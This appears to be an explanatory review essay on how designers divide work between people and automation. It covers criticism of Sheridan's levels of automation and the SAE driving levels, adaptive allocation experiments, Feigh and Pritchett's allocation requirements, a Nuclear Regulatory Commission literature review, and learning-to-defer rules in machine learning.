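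Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of one scale, because this makes more automation seem to mean less control. He separates the two and recommends high levels of both. For example, a camera might set the focus and exposure automatically while letting the photographer see the result and change either setting. This is a good objection to treating the scale as a measure of human control, although Sheridan's scheme is less rigid than a single line suggests. Sheridan and Nadler noted that a system can offer its user several levels of automation, as an airliner's autopilot and flight management system do.

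Jamieson and Skraaning complain, more practically, that the levels predict human performance poorly in complex work. They also describe practitioners who tried the levels and abandoned them. Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a rigid hierarchy, then found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling for oil and gas, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked whether anybody there found them useful, and nobody said yes.

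Jamieson and Skraaning also think that the levels narrow the questions designers ask. Designers who only choose how much to automate may never consider, for example, whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest. They see Sidney Dekker and David Woods's 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or abracadabra?* as a response to the same problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends the levels of automation as "handy" and says researchers should be reluctant to discard them before they have a replacement. He wants finer-grained models. They reply that after 65 years the trouble probably lies in the concepts, as Jordan had argued about function allocation in 1963, so more detail won't help. Kaber's defence is reasonable if the levels serve as a vocabulary, which can be useful without predicting anything, but it is much weaker if designers rely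 on them to predict how safely people will perform.

The best-known descendants of the scale are the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which the engineering body SAE International defined and the US road safety regulator NHTSA adopted. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that these levels focus on what the car can do and neglect how the driver and the car work together. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches for hazards, decides when the system is suitable and takes over immediately when needed. Canellas and Haga call this a textbook case of leftover allocation, because the driver is left with the monitoring.

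Kaber cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. Sheridan disagreed in his 2018 comment on Kaber's paper, which Canellas and Haga quote. He wrote that his levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave the NHTSA categories as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. SAE likewise describes its levels as a classification that imposes no requirements. But Canellas and Haga note that many US states allowed nothing above level 2 without formal regulation, so the classification already affected which cars manufacturers could put on the road.

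## Has anyone found a reliable method since?

The answer depends on what a method has to do. The word "algorithm" in Sheridan's title suggests a demanding standard. Any two teams using the method would reach the same allocation. They would be able to use it before anyone builds the system, because that is when designers have to choose. The method would also predict how well the people and machines will perform together, accurately enough for designers to compare allocations.

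A method can be useful without doing all this. For example, a checklist may stop a team from overlooking something important, even though two teams that complete it carefully could still divide the work differently.

### Adaptive allocation

Many researchers have put their hopes in adaptive allocation, which moves work between people and machines during operation. Inagaki traces the idea to a 1974 US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action.

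An adaptive system needs a rule for when to shift the work. One such rule might be: "if the operator's estimated workload falls below this value, hand the steering back." Inagaki's account covers several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The designer lists events likely to overload the operator, and the automation steps in when one occurs | The same event may burden one operator much more than another |
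| Measured performance | The system tracks the operator's results and takes over some work when they slip | The slip has already happened by the time the system measures it |
| Physiological signals | Sensors record, for example, heart rate or pupil size, and software estimates the workload | Sensors may react to brief fluctuations, and operators may dislike constant monitoring |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts when the operator will have too much to do | Accurate models are hard to build |

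Designers also have to decide who may make the shift, and the experiments that Inagaki reviews have conflicting results. In 1991, Hancock and two colleagues found that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to switch on the automation. In a 1993 experiment, letting the computer decide likewise had a slight disadvantage. But in other experiments, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload could change suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to use it. The best choice seems to depend on the operator's condition and the pace of events, neither of which a designer can know in advance.

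Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, nevertheless declared the 1997 debate settled. They wrote that researchers had since given "a resounding response of 'for'" to the question of whether anyone could allocate functions rationally. As evidence, they cited the development of adaptive automation, which they described as assigning functions rationally in real time. Hancock had argued for this side in 1997, and his co-authors had spent much of their careers studying how people work with automation, so they were partly judging their own work.

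Raja Parasuraman, who wrote the article's history of the field, cites experiments in which adaptive automation partly relieved uneven workload, complacency and poor awareness of the situation. But he also lists unresolved issues, including how the methods of adaptation compare and whether the system or the user should start a change. These are the main choices in designing an adaptive system.

Glenn Wilson, a co-author, adds that timing the help is especially difficult in highly automated systems. The operator of such a system mostly watches, which gives the computer little behaviour to measure, and help at the wrong moment can add to the operator's work. Wilson favours physiological signals for this reason. The article concludes that researchers still need to apply established theories to "quantitatively predict optimal states" of the human–machine combination.

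That is a large concession, because a reliable method would have to supply such predictions. The research that Hancock and colleagues describe answers the 1997 motion well, but it does not give designers a procedure for finding the right allocation. Before building an adaptive system, designers still have to decide which functions can shift between people and machines and what will trigger a shift.

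### Two experiments

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain activity to trigger automation. Twelve students finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse managed simulated traffic while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). For each student, the software first learned to distinguish an easy three-minute sample of traffic from a hard one, with an average accuracy of about 75%.

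Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios, each with five easy minutes, five transitional minutes and five hard minutes. In one scenario, the display changed whenever the student's workload index, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above a threshold. It then showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft irrelevant to the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft that was calling and made collision warnings more conspicuous. In the other scenario, these aids stayed off.

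The aids came on more often in the hard period than in the easy one (*p* = 0.04). With the aids available, the students reacted faster (*p* = 0.045), and their workload index in the hard period was lower (*p* = 0.04). Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the scenarios (*p* = 0.068). This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the group had only twelve students and several results were only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

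The experiment also had no condition in which the aids stayed on throughout, so the students may simply have benefited from a better display, whether or not it adapted to them. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this.

Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, compared adaptive help with constant help. Sixty undergraduates operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle had to steer it along a route, watch a video feed for armed enemies and notice when symbols on a map appeared, disappeared or moved. The work put a heavy load on their vision, but the steering was fairly easy.

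One group of 31 students heard a sound whenever the map changed, and the other 29 students had a vehicle that drove itself. Each student tried their group's aid in a constant form and in an adaptive form that came on only when the map task became harder. Compared with the constant form, the adaptive form reduced workload in the group with sound alerts but increased it in the group with automatic driving.

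The experimenters had predicted that adapting would help only if the aid relieved the mental resource under most strain, which here was vision. They were right about the direction of the effect on workload, so a designer could use their theory to rule out some poor choices. But the theory gives a designer no way to weigh one effect against another. The students with sound alerts performed better and worried less than those with automatic driving, though they also reported more time pressure and effort.

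### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers have assumed that as automation increases, routine performance improves but people become predictably less able to cope when the automation fails. They reason that people rely on it too much and poorly remember actions they did not choose. Such a predictable tradeoff would make it easier to choose a level of automation.

Christopher Wickens, in his part of the 2013 article by Hancock and colleagues, argues that this trade-off is far from inevitable. He and four colleagues had reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation could improve routine work without necessarily worsening people's response to a failure. He suggests that clear, intuitive displays may protect performance, and so may training people to understand the automation's logic and to "expect the unexpected". If he is right, the result depends on the display and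 the training as well as the level of automation, and a formula that omits them will often give the wrong answer.

Later evidence, from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Wickens co-wrote, was less encouraging. On average, more automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. The losses seemed largest where the automation had moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a trade-off that holds on average need not appear in every system, but designers still have to find out whether it will appear in theirs.

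Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex work. Only four of its 18 studies used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing a control room, where the operators are trained professionals.

### Requirements and simulation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett took a more cautious approach. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, they do not look for the best allocation or propose a method for deciding on one. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

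1. Each person or machine must be able to perform each function assigned to it.
2. Each must be able to perform all its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The team must be able to carry out the allocation with a reasonable amount of coordination.
4. The allocation must suit the way the work changes over time.
5. The allocation must result from deliberate design decisions.

The second requirement catches problems that an item-by-item comparison would miss. If an air traffic controller suddenly gives a crew a new route, the pilots may have to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find new charts within a short time. They can do each of these jobs, but perhaps not all of them at once. Automation can reduce the pilots' average workload over a flight and still produce a peak like this one.

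The third requirement is to account for the work that the allocation itself creates. When an airliner's automation flies a descent, a pilot still has to set each new target altitude as the air traffic controller issues it. Each way of dividing the work brings its own coordinating tasks, and a designer has to add them to the original tasks before checking again whether each person or machine can cope. A division that looks efficient on paper may fail because of the communication, waiting and interruptions it causes.

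Adaptive allocation also has this problem. People work better when they can predict what is coming, and Feigh and Pritchett point out that changing the allocation during operation makes the work less predictable. A designer has to weigh this drawback against the benefit of help at the right moment.

Since much of this depends on timing, designers may not see the problems until they simulate the work. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes such a simulation, built in a Georgia Tech project for NASA to which Feigh and Pritchett contributed. It represents a flight as a set of actions, each of which reads or changes something about the aircraft or its surroundings. "Control airspeed", for example, reads the current airspeed and changes it. The researchers assign each action to a simulated pilot or to the automation,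 add the coordination this requires, and run the simulated flight.

They tested four allocations for an airliner's arrival and approach, ranging from mostly manual to highly automated. In the highly automated version, which no airline had yet introduced, controllers would send their instructions straight to the flight computer. The pilot would still set the flaps and landing gear, run the checklists and watch for errors. The researchers combined the four allocations with four scenarios, three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could handle, for a total of 144 combinations. The scenarios included a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind.

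The simulation measures each allocation in eight respects, including workload, interruptions and how well the flight meets its goals. Another is the mismatch between responsibility and authority, which it measures by counting the extra monitoring pilots have to do because they remain responsible for functions the automation performs.

This approach comes closer to a reliable method than anything else in the field. Two teams that use the same model and settings should get the same measurements, and can do so before anyone builds the system. But the designer has to propose the allocations, and the eight measurements may favour different allocations. The predictions also depend on how closely the simulated pilot resembles a real one.

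Johnson counts the measures as validated if they pick up known problems with the different allocations. That is a sensible first test, but an easier one than predicting how a new flight deck will perform with real crews. The report lists stronger validation, a more detailed model of the pilot and the modelling of dynamic allocation as future work. *Modeling human automation function allocation* (2014), a companion to Feigh and Pritchett's paper, notes that researchers can take the same measures from realistic simulations with people or from real operations, which would let them check the predictions.

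### What designers use now

According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods still mainly compare what people and automation can do, and only then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. This is largely the approach of the Fitts list.

New general methods continue to appear. In *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* (2024), Huang, She and colleagues propose one that breaks a task into units and, for each unit, rules out the performers that could not do it and scores the rest for suitability in the current situation. In one of their examples, a person whose workload is high scores 30, and a person with too little time scores 0. These numbers are only illustrations, and experts may have to supply the real ones, so two teams with different experts could easily reach different allocations.

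Huang and colleagues also write that nobody has really practised dynamic allocation in complex safety-critical systems. This is slightly too sweeping, because combat aircraft with automatic ground collision avoidance take control from a pilot who fails to respond. But that system handles one well-defined danger, which is much simpler than continually dividing a whole job between human and machine.

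The broadest recent survey is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review by Dickerson and colleagues. The commission's current guidance on function allocation dates from 2012, but its main technical basis is a report from 1983. The reviewers wanted to know whether research since then justified an update. They searched three databases with 64 search terms and found 8,729 different sources. Screening by title left 2,088, and then by abstract, 638. After reading further and following up reference lists, they kept 123.

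More than 39% of these described purely qualitative methods, which set out criteria for dividing the work but do not measure anything. Nearly 25% were quantitative, and most of the others mixed the two. The reviewers found no meaningful tendency for the quantitative methods to be newer (*r* = 0.04, *p* = 0.61), so the field does not seem to have moved steadily from description towards measurement.

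These counts are only a rough guide. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers set aside the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources. They give function allocation itself as an example of such a broad topic. They used reference lists to find papers this missed, and added 44 suitable ones. They also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a reactor.

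Of the 123 papers in the review, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and all of these favoured dynamic allocation over static. Most wanted the human to control the shifts, but the papers disagreed about what should trigger one. An earlier evaluation for the commission had found the commission's guidance insufficient for reviewing triggers in adaptive systems. Dickerson and colleagues consider qualitative, quantitative and mixed approaches all effective and do not name a best method. They say the choice depends on the system, its risks and how far the design has progressed.

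New reactors may make the problem harder, because physical processes can now perform some safety functions. If a tube ruptures in a steam generator, the protection system normally shuts down the reactor, and the operator follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, naturally circulating water cools the fuel. A list with one column for humans and one for machines has no obvious place for natural circulation, although the operator may still have to monitor it.

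The reviewers propose using large language models and simulators such as Rancor to improve the existing methods. Language models might help a team draft and compare allocations, but the team would still need to test how operators perform.

In June 2025, Idaho National Laboratory published a conference paper, *Function Allocation: Myths, Process, and Emerging Methods*, with the initial findings of a systematic review. It starts with whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work. The paper is meant to give them "more than mere descriptions" of what people and automation will do, so the researchers evidently thought designers still needed this.

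### Learning when to defer

Research on AI has produced a more exact rule for a narrower problem. In "learning to defer", a model handles some cases and passes others to a person, using a rule that it has learned from data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyse the version that aims for the fewest errors. It passes on a case *x* when

P(person is right | *x*) > P(model is right | *x*)

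Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an 85% chance of reading a particular scan correctly, while a radiologist has a 90% chance with scans like it. The rule sends the scan to the radiologist. If the hospital subtracts ten percentage points to account for the radiologist's time, the radiologist's figure falls to 80% and the scan stays with the model. Some of the model's hardest cases may also stay with it, because the radiologist may be even worse at those.

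This is the old comparison of abilities, made for one case at a time and with measured data. Two teams can repeat it if they use the same data, costs and training method, and they can predict its accuracy by testing it on cases they held back. But they can't use it before building the system, because it needs a working model and a record of the person's past decisions. Its predictions may also fail if conditions change or the inputs are misleading. For example, a radiologist who now sees only difficult scans might do worse than the record suggests. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, showed that small, deliberate changes to the inputs can make such a system send cases to the wrong place or overload a chosen expert. They also developed a training method that made the system considerably more resistant to these attacks.
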